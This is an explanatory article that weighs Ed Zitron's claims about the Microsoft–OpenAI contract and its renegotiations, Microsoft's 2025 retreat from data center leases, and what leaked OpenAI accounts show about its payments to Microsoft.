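# Ed Zitron on Microsoft, OpenAI and Azure: the deal, the cancelled leases and the money

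## What deal binds Microsoft and OpenAI, and how did Zitron read its renegotiation?

Ed Zitron is a British technology writer who publishes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At and hosts the podcast *Better Offline*. Since 2024 his main subject has been the money behind generative AI, especially the finances of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and of Microsoft, its largest backer. He is a hostile critic, but he also runs a small public relations firm, EZPR, and does publicity for AI companies, as Craggs (2026) reported in *The Many Sides of Ed Zitron*, a profile for WIRED.

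Zitron argues that OpenAI cannot survive without Microsoft's money and servers, that most of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from OpenAI, and that Microsoft's withdrawal from data center leases in 2025 was a sign of weak demand for AI. These arguments start from the contract between the two companies. Neither had published it when he began writing, so he worked from joint announcements and press leaks, and later from Microsoft's filings.

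### The original bargain

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges, of which only $130 million had arrived by 2019, according to Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2026). Training large models costs far more than that. In 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit arm, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. In return, OpenAI moved its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, which rents out computing power. It also made Microsoft its preferred partner for selling what it built. Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, Microsoft committed a reported $10 billion more and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.

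Semafor reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion, and that a significant portion was Azure credits, meaning prepaid computing rather than cash. By 30 September 2025, Microsoft had funded $11.6 billion of a $13 billion commitment, according to disclosures that Zitron cites in *Premium*, a subscriber newsletter with a free opening.

Press reports said that Microsoft held a 49% stake in OpenAI and would take 75% of its profits until it had recovered its investment. OpenAI also pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, which mattered more in practice because OpenAI had no profits. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers, and until April 2026 it paid OpenAI a share of those sales, a smaller amount than OpenAI paid Microsoft.

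Under one unusual term, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), the human-level AI that OpenAI exists to build. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording back to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which would be hard to prove in court. The Information reported in December 2024 that the 2023 agreement defined it more concretely, as systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. Under that definition, Microsoft would lose its rights at roughly the point where OpenAI could pay its backers in full, which looked distant for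 a company then losing about $5 billion a year.

### Lifeline and competitor

In *How Does OpenAI Survive?*, published in July 2024, Zitron wrote that to last more than two years, OpenAI would have to raise more money than any startup in history, cut its costs enormously, and find uses for its models that nobody had yet imagined. It would also have to manage its partner Microsoft, which was both "a lifeline and a direct source of competition".

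Microsoft was OpenAI's lifeline because OpenAI ran on Azure and Microsoft supplied most of its funding. It was also a competitor, because its licence let it see OpenAI's research and resell its models while it trained a model of its own, MAI-1. Zitron concluded that Microsoft would do well whether or not OpenAI survived. It would collect most of the profits if OpenAI thrived, and if OpenAI collapsed it would still have the models running on its own servers and the right to sell them.

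He added that Microsoft had risked very little. If all of the first $3 billion and a quarter of the 2023 money was cash, Microsoft put in $5.5 billion in cash, compared with the more than $21 billion in profit it earned in a single quarter. He compared the rest of the investment to an airline investing in a company with air miles that the company can spend only with that airline, at a value the airline sets.

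The air-miles comparison captures the lock-in but understates the credits' value. Computing was OpenAI's largest cost, and the company was on track to spend nearly $4 billion in 2024 on Microsoft's servers to run its models, not counting training. Credits for something it had to buy anyway were worth much more to it than surplus air miles. Zitron also overstated his source, quoting Semafor's "significant portion" and concluding from it that the investment was "predominantly" credits. He did warn readers that the terms were secret and marked his guesses as guesses. One of his doubts was whether the $2 billion investment of 2021 existed, since he could find no announcement of it, but the investment was real.

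Zitron already had better evidence than the credits that OpenAI depended on Microsoft. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft's executives planned to use Microsoft's leverage to bring him back. According to a New Yorker passage quoted by Naked Capitalism, that leverage included billions that Microsoft had pledged but not yet paid. Altman returned within days, and most of the board changed.

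That autumn, Zitron examined OpenAI's finances in *OpenAI Is A Bad Business*. OpenAI expected revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 and a loss of about $5 billion, so it was spending $8.7 billion, or $2.35 for every dollar of revenue. He applied the same ratio to OpenAI's 2025 revenue target of $11.6 billion and got costs of more than $27 billion. Even at half that cost, he noted, OpenAI would lose $2 billion. A fixed ratio is a crude forecast, because costs need not rise in proportion to revenue. But he concluded only that OpenAI would have to keep raising money for years, and its own fundraising documents indicated that it would need to raise more in the year ahead.

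By April 2025, Zitron was arguing that OpenAI's failure would take down the companies building data centers for it. *OpenAI Is A Systemic Risk To The Tech Industry*, published in Where's Your Ed At, pointed to two bottlenecks. The first was chips. Stargate, OpenAI's own data center project, would have perhaps 16,000 of Nvidia's newest processors running by summer 2025, while Microsoft had promised OpenAI 300,000 by the end of that year. Zitron wrote that OpenAI's "only real choice" was Microsoft or CoreWeave, a much smaller company that rents out AI chips. The second bottleneck was legal, because OpenAI had to become a for-profit company to collect all of its latest funding. He did not see how it could do that by October 2026, let alone by the end of 2025.

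Zitron was wrong about the conversion, which OpenAI completed on 28 October 2025. His view that OpenAI had nearly run out of willing partners was out of date within months. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, recounts that OpenAI signed large computing contracts in 2025 with Oracle, CoreWeave, Nscale, SB Energy, Amazon and Google. A signed contract doesn't mean the data center is running yet, and Zitron's doubts about how fast anyone could build were reasonable.

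### The argument of June 2025

Microsoft had already stopped being OpenAI's exclusive hosting provider in late January 2025. OpenAI could now buy computing elsewhere, but Microsoft had the first option on the business. The larger matter of the conversion was still unresolved, and by June the two companies were fighting over it in the press.

Zitron covered the dispute in *Monologue* (2025), a podcast episode of 20 June, and in *Why Did Microsoft Invest In OpenAI?*, a newsletter from the same month. Most of his facts came from The Information and The Wall Street Journal.

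OpenAI could not become a for-profit company without Microsoft's consent, because Microsoft held contractual claims on its profits and technology. OpenAI had announced a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and had received $10 billion of it. If the conversion failed by the end of 2025, SoftBank could limit the remainder to another $10 billion, cutting the round to $20 billion. Zitron had put the loss at $10 billion in April, and took the larger figure of $20 billion from the Journal's reporting. Without the conversion, OpenAI could also never go public. Its investors could then cash out only by selling their shares privately, and new investors would be harder to find.

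Zitron said OpenAI was offering Microsoft nothing in exchange for this consent. OpenAI wanted to swap Microsoft's 49% share of future profits for 33% of the new company, cut the revenue share from 20% to 10%, and shut Microsoft out of its future technology. It threatened to accuse Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior if Microsoft refused. Zitron, who said Microsoft "holds all the cards", found the threat absurd because Microsoft employed about 2,000 lawyers, any case would take years, and OpenAI would be attacking its main supplier and main financial backer.

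Zitron also argued that Microsoft might refuse. The Financial Times had reported that the company was prepared to walk away from the talks. Since Microsoft had the models, the research and the servers, it could replace OpenAI's branding with its own and send ChatGPT's users to its assistant, Copilot. He wrote in the newsletter that Microsoft "appears to be willing to let it die".

To explain why Microsoft would treat its own investment this way, Zitron cited a report in The Information that several of the company's top executives had expected OpenAI's business to fail eventually, even if its technology was good. According to Naked Capitalism's summary, he offered two explanations. One was that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had taken a risk because he believed OpenAI could make huge profits and wanted its intellectual property. The other was that Microsoft had always expected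 OpenAI to fail and had invested to get its technology and customers, without much of a plan.

The Information's report doesn't give enough support for the second explanation. Its source was one former manager, who had discussed the matter with the executives. Zitron quotes that attribution in full near the top of his newsletter, but a few paragraphs later he drops it and states flatly that top executives "believed OpenAI would die" when they gave it $10 billion. Even if the manager's account is accurate, it describes what some executives thought of OpenAI's prospects and doesn't explain why Microsoft invested. Many investors back a company they think will probably fail, because the payoff is large if it succeeds or because the deal gives them something else worth having, as the licence did for Microsoft.

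The claim that Microsoft would let OpenAI die has a similar weakness. Reports during a negotiation that one side is ready to walk away are poor evidence of what it will do, since a company that badly wants a deal has good reason to spread them. Zitron warned that a report of Microsoft accepting a stake of about 35% "could easily be a leak from OpenAI", but he was much less skeptical of the leaks from Microsoft's side.

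Zitron also understated OpenAI's leverage. As he pointed out himself, OpenAI was Azure's largest customer, so if it collapsed, Microsoft would have lost a great deal of business as well as the value of its stake. OpenAI could also threaten to invoke the AGI clause. The Journal reported that Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI. The $100 billion test made the threat doubtful, but Microsoft could hardly ignore it because its products depended on OpenAI's models.

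Zitron was more careful in the podcast than in the newsletter. He saw "a decent chance" that Microsoft would make some concessions to keep its hold on OpenAI, but also a chance that it would let the company die.

### What Microsoft agreed to

Microsoft made concessions. Under the agreement it announced on 28 October (Microsoft, 2025), it backed the conversion and received about 27% of the new company. That stake was worth roughly $135 billion, about ten times what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. The funding that Zitron had thought was at risk also came through. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) noted that SoftBank had reportedly approved $22.5 billion a few days earlier, on condition that OpenAI finish the restructuring.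 Zitron had therefore been right that Microsoft's consent was worth tens of billions of dollars to OpenAI.

Of the demands Zitron listed in June, OpenAI came close to getting the one on Microsoft's stake. Microsoft's 27% was 32.5% before dilution from recent funding rounds, almost exactly the 33% OpenAI had proposed. OpenAI got no cut in the revenue share, which stayed at 20%, though it could spread the payments over a longer period. It lost on future technology. Microsoft extended its rights to models and products through 2032, and those rights covered models built after AGI for the first time. OpenAI withheld only its consumer hardware and, starting in 2030 or when it reached AGI, whichever came first, its confidential research methods.

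OpenAI also gave up the power to decide alone whether it had achieved AGI. Under the agreement, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such claim. Until then, the revenue share would continue, and Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to the technology and to selling access to the models through Azure. Microsoft, in turn, gave up its first option on OpenAI's computing business.

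Most observers thought Microsoft had done well. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, wrote that it appeared to have won substantial concessions, and Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's shares rose about 2% on the day. Analysts at BNP Paribas, whom Axios quoted in *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025), welcomed the end of a long uncertainty and thought the $250 billion should calm fears that Microsoft was giving the work away to rivals. All this fits Zitron's picture of a company in the stronger bargaining position, but not his picture of one indifferent to whether OpenAI survived, since Microsoft used its veto to get better terms.

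Zitron's next newsletters covered other subjects. The free opening of *Premium*, which he published shortly after the deal, discusses OpenAI's losses but not the new contract. His longest piece on Microsoft, *The Hater's Guide To Microsoft* (February 2026), is for paying subscribers.

The October terms lasted six months. On 27 April 2026 Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) published the same short list of amendments. OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud provider, although they still launch first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft has stopped paying OpenAI a share of its sales. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft at the same rate through 2030, up to an undisclosed total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads those words as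 the end of the AGI clause, and no other reading seems plausible. Only two months earlier, the companies had jointly said that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged.

| | 2023 agreement | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Azure only; from January 2025, Microsoft has first option | No first option; OpenAI to buy $250 billion more of Azure | Azure is the "primary" cloud |
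| Selling OpenAI's models | OpenAI and Microsoft only | Azure keeps exclusive access to the API (the channel for developers) until AGI | Any cloud provider |
| Microsoft's licence | Ends at AGI | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| OpenAI pays Microsoft | 20% of revenue | 20% until a panel verifies AGI | 20% through 2030, with a cap |
| Microsoft pays OpenAI | A share of its sales of OpenAI's models | The same | Nothing |
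| Microsoft's stake | Reported 49% of profits | About 27% of the company | Still a major shareholder |

According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026), in April Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models in exchange for keeping all the revenue from its own sales of them. It also no longer risks losing OpenAI's payments if AGI is declared. OpenAI got a cap on those payments, but not the lower rate it had asked for in 2025. Outsiders can't tell how much the cap is worth without knowing its size.

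The bigger gain for OpenAI was access to other companies' customers. Foley (2026) points out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses. Now it had Microsoft's formal permission to offer all its products through them. Amazon announced the next day that it would sell OpenAI's models. Its cloud chief, Matt Garman, said in an interview that customers had been asking for the models for a very long time, Bloomberg reported in *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026).

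## Did Microsoft's cancelled data center leases show weak demand for AI?

On 21 February 2025, a month after Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's exclusive host, the brokerage TD Cowen told clients that Microsoft was backing out of data center deals. Its analysts relied on channel checks (inquiries with landlords, builders and other suppliers), not inside information.

Some of the deals were much firmer than others. Microsoft had cancelled leases in the US for "a couple of hundred megawatts", as Vlastelica and Purnell reported in *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says* (2025). (The industry measures data centers by the power they can draw, and a 100-megawatt one is large.) It had also stopped converting statements of qualifications into leases. These are signed documents that set a lease's terms, and by TD Cowen's count, close to 100% of them become leases. Microsoft had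 walked away from several deals of more than 100 megawatts that were still under negotiation, and from at least five parcels of land. It had also let letters of intent for more than a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) expire. These letters state that a company intends to lease or buy a site, and they often aren't binding.

Microsoft cited delays in bringing power to the sites as its grounds for getting out of the leases, according to Redmondmag's *Analysts Warn of AI Cooling with Microsoft Cancellation of AI Datacenter Leases*. TD Cowen regarded this as a tactic and noted that Meta had used it when cutting back its metaverse plans.

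The analysts first guessed that Microsoft had too much data center capacity, though they stressed that this was only their interpretation. They thought Microsoft had planned its capacity on a forecast that included more work for OpenAI, and that some of the resulting sites didn't suit ordinary cloud customers. Microsoft had paused construction at one of these sites, in Wisconsin, which TD Cowen understood to be for OpenAI. On 24 February the analysts added that OpenAI was turning to other partners, including Oracle, and that the overall effect on demand for leased data centers was "net neutral".

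A month later, *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe* (Babu, 2025) reported that TD Cowen had raised its estimate to 2 gigawatts of projects abandoned in the US and Europe in six months. The analysts still described an oversupply relative to Microsoft's own forecast, but they attributed the retreat largely to its decision not to support additional training work for OpenAI. They also found that Google had taken up the capacity abroad and Meta the capacity in the US.

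### Zitron's reading

In March 2025, between the two notes, Zitron complained in *Power Cut* that just about everybody had missed the most important line in the February note, the one about expired letters of intent. That was not quite fair, because Bloomberg had reported the gigawatt near the end of its story. But Bloomberg had led with the couple of hundred megawatts, and Zitron was right that the larger number changed how the note should be read.

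Zitron estimated that the 1 gigawatt was about 14% of Microsoft's data center capacity. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, had reported that Microsoft had 5 gigawatts in April 2024 and planned to add 1 by October and another 1.5 in the first half of 2025. Zitron estimated from this that Microsoft had between 6 and 7 gigawatts when he wrote, and he divided by 7. His figure is cautious, since dividing by 6 would give 17%, and he left out the cancelled leases, the land and the deals under negotiation. He added that a gigawatt is roughly what all the data centers in London or Tokyo use.

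The 14% figure compares sites Microsoft might have opened years later with capacity it was already running. It gives a sense of how big the abandoned plans were, but not of how far Microsoft had cut its expansion, because Zitron didn't know how much capacity was still planned.

Zitron wrote that large data centers take three to six years to complete, so companies build them for the demand they expect. He argued that Microsoft could judge that demand better than anyone because it hosted OpenAI, held the largest stake in it, resold its models through Azure and sold AI products of its own. He concluded that if Microsoft had stopped reserving data center space, it "does not believe there is future growth in generative AI" and had lost faith in OpenAI too.

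Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, had told investors in July 2024 and again in January 2025 that demand exceeded capacity. Zitron asked why a company short of capacity would cancel leases. A Microsoft spokesperson told the press that recent investments had left the company "well positioned to meet our current and increasing customer demand", and that it might "strategically pace or adjust" its building in some areas but would keep growing in all regions. Zitron took this as a sign that Microsoft had built too much, and cited a podcast interview in which Nadella had predicted "overbuild". Microsoft also repeated its plan to spend more than $80 billion on infrastructure in the fiscal year ending in June 2025. Zitron doubted it could spend that much while giving up sites, because he thought new hardware would account for far less.

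Zitron anticipated several objections. He argued that if Microsoft was only waiting for Nvidia's next chips, it would still need buildings to put them in, and the chips weren't going to be three years late. If the sites lacked power, he argued, Microsoft would have to be signing letters for another gigawatt somewhere else. He expected some readers to object that he had counted leases and ignored the sites Microsoft buys, and he replied, citing the property firm CBRE, that leases account for most data center spending by hyperscalers, the few companies that run cloud computing at the largest scale. He gave Google's and Amazon's plans less weight because he considered those companies less exposed to generative AI.

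Zitron was least convincing on the possibility that OpenAI was moving its computing elsewhere. He said this "might be true", but asked whether Microsoft, which still sold OpenAI's models through Azure, didn't expect enough growth there to use the space. He also asked whether Microsoft made money from hosting OpenAI, or whether the 75% discount it gave OpenAI prevented that. These are fair questions, but they don't rule out that explanation.

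Zitron called letters of intent "likely the weakest part of the argument" because they are not always binding. He noted that statements of qualifications aren't binding either, though landlords treat them as the signal to start building.

### How far Microsoft pulled back

SemiAnalysis gave a fuller account at the end of April in *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Barkin, 2025). The firm said it had told clients in December, two months before TD Cowen's note, that Microsoft was withdrawing from leasing deals. It estimated that Microsoft had withdrawn from well over 2 gigawatts of non-binding deals in two quarters and had stopped signing new leases.

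Microsoft had also frozen 1.5 gigawatts of its own construction, at sites due to open in 2025 and 2026. Photographs showed slow groundwork and no building shells, although the sites already had power and permits. This supported Zitron better than his own reply about leases and purchases did, since Microsoft had slowed both. It also makes a power shortage a less likely explanation, at least at those sites.

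But Microsoft still had about 5 gigawatts under binding leases, due to start operating between 2025 and 2028. If Zitron's estimate of its existing capacity was right, those leases alone would increase it by more than 70%. SemiAnalysis expected the leasing freeze to have no effect until 2027, though the construction freeze would have an effect sooner. Zitron's claim that Microsoft had "effectively given up on further data center expansion" was false as first written, but true once he added that he meant expansion at the pace Microsoft had once promised.

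The report also explains why Microsoft held so many letters of intent. From early 2023 to mid-2024, Microsoft took more than 60% of all newly leased capacity, and it signed letters across the market, which kept other companies from taking those sites. A letter signed partly for that purpose is more like an option than a forecast, so letting it lapse is even weaker evidence about expected demand than Zitron had conceded.

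In November 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that Microsoft had given up more than 3.5 gigawatts of capacity it would otherwise have built by 2028 (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025, *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*). The firm sells its data center model to chip buyers and their financiers, who have a financial stake in the AI build-out. Only subscribers get the site-by-site detail, so outsiders can't check the number. Still, TD Cowen had found a retreat of similar size in leasing through its own contacts, and nobody at Microsoft denied that it had slowed down in places. Zitron was right that Microsoft had pulled back, and that the retreat was much larger than a couple of hundred megawatts.

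### OpenAI's part in it

TD Cowen and SemiAnalysis both linked the retreat to OpenAI, but neither meant that OpenAI needed fewer servers. *Power Cut* itself cites a report in The Information that OpenAI was frustrated that Microsoft wasn't supplying servers fast enough, and one in The Wall Street Journal that Microsoft was tired of being asked for more. It also quotes TD Cowen's finding of a "commensurate rise in demand from Oracle" for the Stargate project.

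Much of OpenAI's training work was moving to a 1.2-gigawatt site that Oracle and the developer Crusoe were building in Abilene, Texas. OpenAI also signed a five-year, $11.9 billion contract with CoreWeave, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft downshifts on data centers*, which summarizes SemiAnalysis's April report.

SemiAnalysis blames Microsoft's slowness for part of this. More than two years after breaking ground in Wisconsin, Microsoft still hadn't opened the first phase. Oracle broke ground in Abilene in May 2024 and had computers running there by September 2025. (Sixteen months is also a good deal less than the three to six years in Zitron's first premise, though Abilene was far from finished.)

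The rest was Microsoft's choice. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues calculate that if Microsoft had taken all of OpenAI's business, OpenAI would have made up close to half of Azure's revenue within a few years, at a lower return than Microsoft was used to. Oracle took the work instead, and in a year signed contracts with OpenAI worth more than $420 billion. SemiAnalysis expects about $150 billion of that to be gross profit, and thinks Microsoft was foolish to let it go.

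Nadella still defends the choice. On the October 2026 earnings call, he said he wanted a broad base of customers and that having "like four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you" is not a business, Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. Executives have an incentive to say they didn't want a contract they lost, but his explanation matches the one SemiAnalysis gave a year earlier, when it was criticizing him.

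So OpenAI was probably the main reason for the retreat, and Zitron was right that Microsoft did not want to support OpenAI's expansion alone. But it doesn't follow that Microsoft had lost faith in OpenAI, as he also claimed. A supplier can decline to let one customer grow to half its sales without expecting that customer to fail. Microsoft also took on much more of OpenAI's business in their October 2025 deal.

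### Whether demand was weak

Demand for Microsoft's own AI products was somewhat weak. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis believed, based on anecdotes and order volumes, that business customers were buying less AI from Microsoft than it had expected. In its November report, SemiAnalysis went further and blamed Microsoft's loss of ground on "tepidness and a lack of belief in AI". If that is right, Zitron had judged the company's attitude to AI fairly well.

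Zitron was wrong to treat Microsoft's outlook as a reliable guide to the market. Microsoft knew about its own orders and OpenAI's use of its servers, but not what Meta was about to order from other cloud companies. SemiAnalysis names Meta as one of the buyers whose demand Microsoft underestimated.

Microsoft's cancellations also don't show that total demand fell. If OpenAI moves a gigawatt of work from Microsoft to Oracle, Microsoft needs a gigawatt less, but the total stays the same. Evidence of a real fall would be sites that nobody else wanted, or falling rents. Oracle, Meta, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon took the sites Microsoft gave up. Microsoft's share of the capacity that hyperscalers had leased in advance dropped from more than 60% at its peak to less than 25%, while the other companies' leasing increased.

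Zitron couldn't have known in early March who would take the sites. But TD Cowen had already called the effect "net neutral", and Zitron had quoted its comment about Oracle. He discounted Oracle's demand because Stargate depended on money he thought neither OpenAI nor its backer SoftBank had. That is a serious worry about who will pay for the data centers, but it is separate from the argument about what Microsoft could see.

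Microsoft changed course within months. Hood had expected the capacity shortage to ease in the fiscal year that began in July 2025. By October she had dropped that forecast and told analysts, "We know we're behind", according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). The company now planned to increase its AI capacity by more than 80% in a year and roughly double its data center footprint in two years (CRN Asia, *Microsoft Q1 earnings*). Because new buildings take time, it also rented chips from neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that specialize in renting them out, and resold the computing at a thinner margin. SemiAnalysis called this "the worst option", and a company with idle data centers would have had no reason to take it.

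On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft said it had added a gigawatt of capacity in a single quarter, nearly the total covered by the letters of intent that had alarmed Zitron (Microsoft, 2026). Hood said that demand still exceeded supply, and she repeated this in October, according to *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

Her statement alone is weak evidence, because Microsoft was saying the same thing in January 2025 while it was letting sites go, and Zitron had good reason to be suspicious of it. Sales are better evidence. Wheatley (2026) notes in *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* that Azure took in $33.17 billion in the quarter to September 2026, the first time Microsoft had given the figure in dollars. That was 48% more than a year before, up from 43% growth in the previous quarter. Hood had said in July that whenever engineers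 got more capacity out of existing machines, customers bought it within the same quarter.

Microsoft's capital expenditure, its spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips, was $45.2 billion in the September quarter. It had forecast more than $50 billion, as Bishop (2026) notes in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*. Hood attributed the gap to outside suppliers who delivered some computing capacity late, which would mean it was not another retreat like the one in 2025.

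Microsoft expects to spend about $170 billion in 2026. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) compares this with $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, Google's parent, and up to $145 billion at Meta. Part of Microsoft's total reflects higher component prices, so capacity has grown less than spending. But the total also leaves out many leases. The Information observed after the summer's results that Microsoft relies on neoclouds and other landlords much more heavily than Amazon or Google does, which holds down its reported spending.

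The breakdown of that spending also answers Zitron's question about the $80 billion. About three quarters of the September quarter's total, or $34 billion, went on short-lived equipment such as chips. Buildings and land make up the smaller part, so Microsoft can give up sites and still spend more each year. When an analyst asked Hood in July how the company would protect itself if the industry had overbuilt, she said it would "just slow down" its purchases of chips. If Microsoft did lose confidence in AI, the first clear sign would probably be in its chip orders rather than in the leases Zitron was looking at in early 2025.

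Zitron proposed a test near the end of *Power Cut*. He wrote that Microsoft might soon have all the capacity it needed, in which case "it'll be interesting to see whether their peers follow suit". Its peers did not follow suit. Google's cloud revenue grew 82% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the investor Tunguz, and Alphabet's capital expenditure that quarter was larger than Microsoft's.

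Demand for computing was therefore not weak, either in 2025 or since. It is less certain that all the buyers can pay, because some of the largest are AI companies that depend on investors. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has promised to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing by May 2033, even if it doesn't use it all, as Herrera (2026) reports in *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*. Shareholders are also nervous about the cost of the build-out. On 30 October 2026, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because of worries about AI spending. Of the five biggest spenders, all but Microsoft had paid out more cash than they took in during the previous quarter.

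## What do the leaked accounts show about OpenAI's payments to Microsoft?

OpenAI is a private company, so in 2025 most public knowledge of its finances came from forecasts and investor documents that reporters had seen. Zitron reported on two leaks. The first, in November 2025, covered OpenAI's payments to Microsoft by quarter. The second, in June 2026, came from OpenAI's audited accounts and contradicts much of what he had concluded from the first.

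### The November 2025 documents

In *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, Zitron reported how much OpenAI had spent on Azure for inference (running trained models to answer users) and how much it had paid Microsoft under the 20% revenue share. He discussed the data with a Financial Times reporter before publishing, and both companies declined to comment to the newspaper.

| Quarter | Inference on Azure ($ million) | Revenue share paid to Microsoft ($ million) | Implied minimum revenue ($ million) |
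|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 547 | 77 | 387 |
| Q2 2024 | 748 | 110 | 548 |
| Q3 2024 | 1,005 | 139 | 696 |
| Q4 2024 | 1,467 | 168 | 839 |
| Q1 2025 | 2,075 | 206 | 1,032 |
| Q2 2025 | 2,947 | 248 | 1,242 |
| Q3 2025 | 3,648 | 411 | 2,056 |

Zitron's documents show that OpenAI spent $3.77 billion on inference in 2024 and $8.67 billion in the first nine months of 2025, far more than anyone had reported. The Information had reported $2 billion for 2024. It had also reported that OpenAI's entire cost of revenue (the direct cost of serving customers) was $2.5 billion in the first half of 2025, when the documents show $5.02 billion for inference alone.

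Zitron calculated the last column by dividing Microsoft's receipts from OpenAI by 0.2, assuming Microsoft gets 20% of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft received $493.8 million in 2024, which implies OpenAI revenue of $2.47 billion, though the press had reported $3.7 billion. The $865.9 million it received in the first nine months of 2025 implies $4.33 billion. Zitron wrote "at least" before these figures because he knew that Microsoft also paid OpenAI. It owed OpenAI 20% of its sales of OpenAI's models, and apparently a share of revenue from its search engine, Bing.

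By this calculation, OpenAI spent $2 on inference in 2025 for every dollar it earned. Zitron wrote that inference spending "appears to scale linearly above revenue", but in his table the ratio of inference spending to revenue rose from about 1.4 in early 2024 to 2.4 in the second quarter of 2025. It then fell to 1.8, because the revenue share grew 66% in a quarter when inference spending grew 24%.

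### The audited accounts

The second leak was better evidence because people familiar with the matter confirmed its numbers to the Financial Times. Zitron had shared them with the newspaper before publishing them on 15 June 2026 in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The newspaper ran its own story, *OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO*.

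OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, while its costs rose from $12.48 billion to $34 billion. Its operating loss grew from $8.78 billion to $20.92 billion. The $38.5 billion loss in Zitron's headline was larger mainly because of an accounting charge. Before OpenAI's conversion, its investors held rights that accounting rules treated as a debt, which grew on paper as the company became more valuable. A person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the charge was about $30 billion and should not recur.

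The accounts also break down the $17.2 billion that Microsoft charged OpenAI in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* works out Microsoft's share of each type of cost:

| Type of cost, 2025 | OpenAI's total ($ billion) | Charged by Microsoft ($ billion) | Microsoft's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 19.18 | 10.59 | 55% |
| Cost of revenue | 7.50 | 6.05 | 81% |
| Sales and marketing | 5.73 | 0.53 | 9% |
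| General and administrative | 1.57 | 0.04 | 3% |
| Total | 34.0 | 17.2 | 51% |

In 2025, half of OpenAI's spending went to Microsoft, whose charges exceeded OpenAI's revenue by $4 billion. At the end of the year OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion, about two and a half months of charges at the 2025 average. Of the documents Zitron has published, these accounts best support his claim about OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft.

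### The missing revenue

The audited revenue for 2024 matches the $3.7 billion the press had reported. Zitron's method had missed a third of it.

The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* had already relayed a possible explanation from TechCrunch, whose source said the leaked payments were net of what Microsoft owed OpenAI. If so, dividing them by 0.2 would understate OpenAI's revenue.

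This explanation fits the 2024 figures. Twenty percent of $3.7 billion is $740 million, so Microsoft would have had to subtract $246 million. At a 20% rate, it would have earned about $1.2 billion from Bing and from selling OpenAI's models, which is believable for a company of its size.

This explanation works less well for 2025. OpenAI's reported revenue for the first half was $4.3 billion, and 20% of that is $860 million. The documents show payments to Microsoft of $455 million, about $405 million less. But the audited accounts show that Microsoft paid OpenAI only $303 million in the whole year, which is less than the six-month gap.

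The $4.3 billion figure came from the press, but a rougher check against the audited total gives the same result. OpenAI was earning $2 billion a month by the end of 2025, according to the Financial Times, so it can hardly have earned much more than $6 billion in the last quarter. Subtracting that from the audited total leaves at least $7 billion for the first nine months, and Microsoft's 20% share would be $1.4 billion. The leaked payments fall about $550 million short of that.

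The net explanation could still be right if OpenAI's accounts record the subtracted money elsewhere, for example as a reduction in costs, and if the $303 million was for something else. Cape Fear Advisors count the $303 million as part of OpenAI's revenue, but Zitron reports only that Microsoft paid it.

Another possibility is that the 20% didn't apply to all revenue. The Verge had described it as a share of what OpenAI earns from ChatGPT and its API. But the exempt revenue would have had to be a third of the total in 2024 and nearly half in early 2025, which is a lot to have come from outside OpenAI's two main products.

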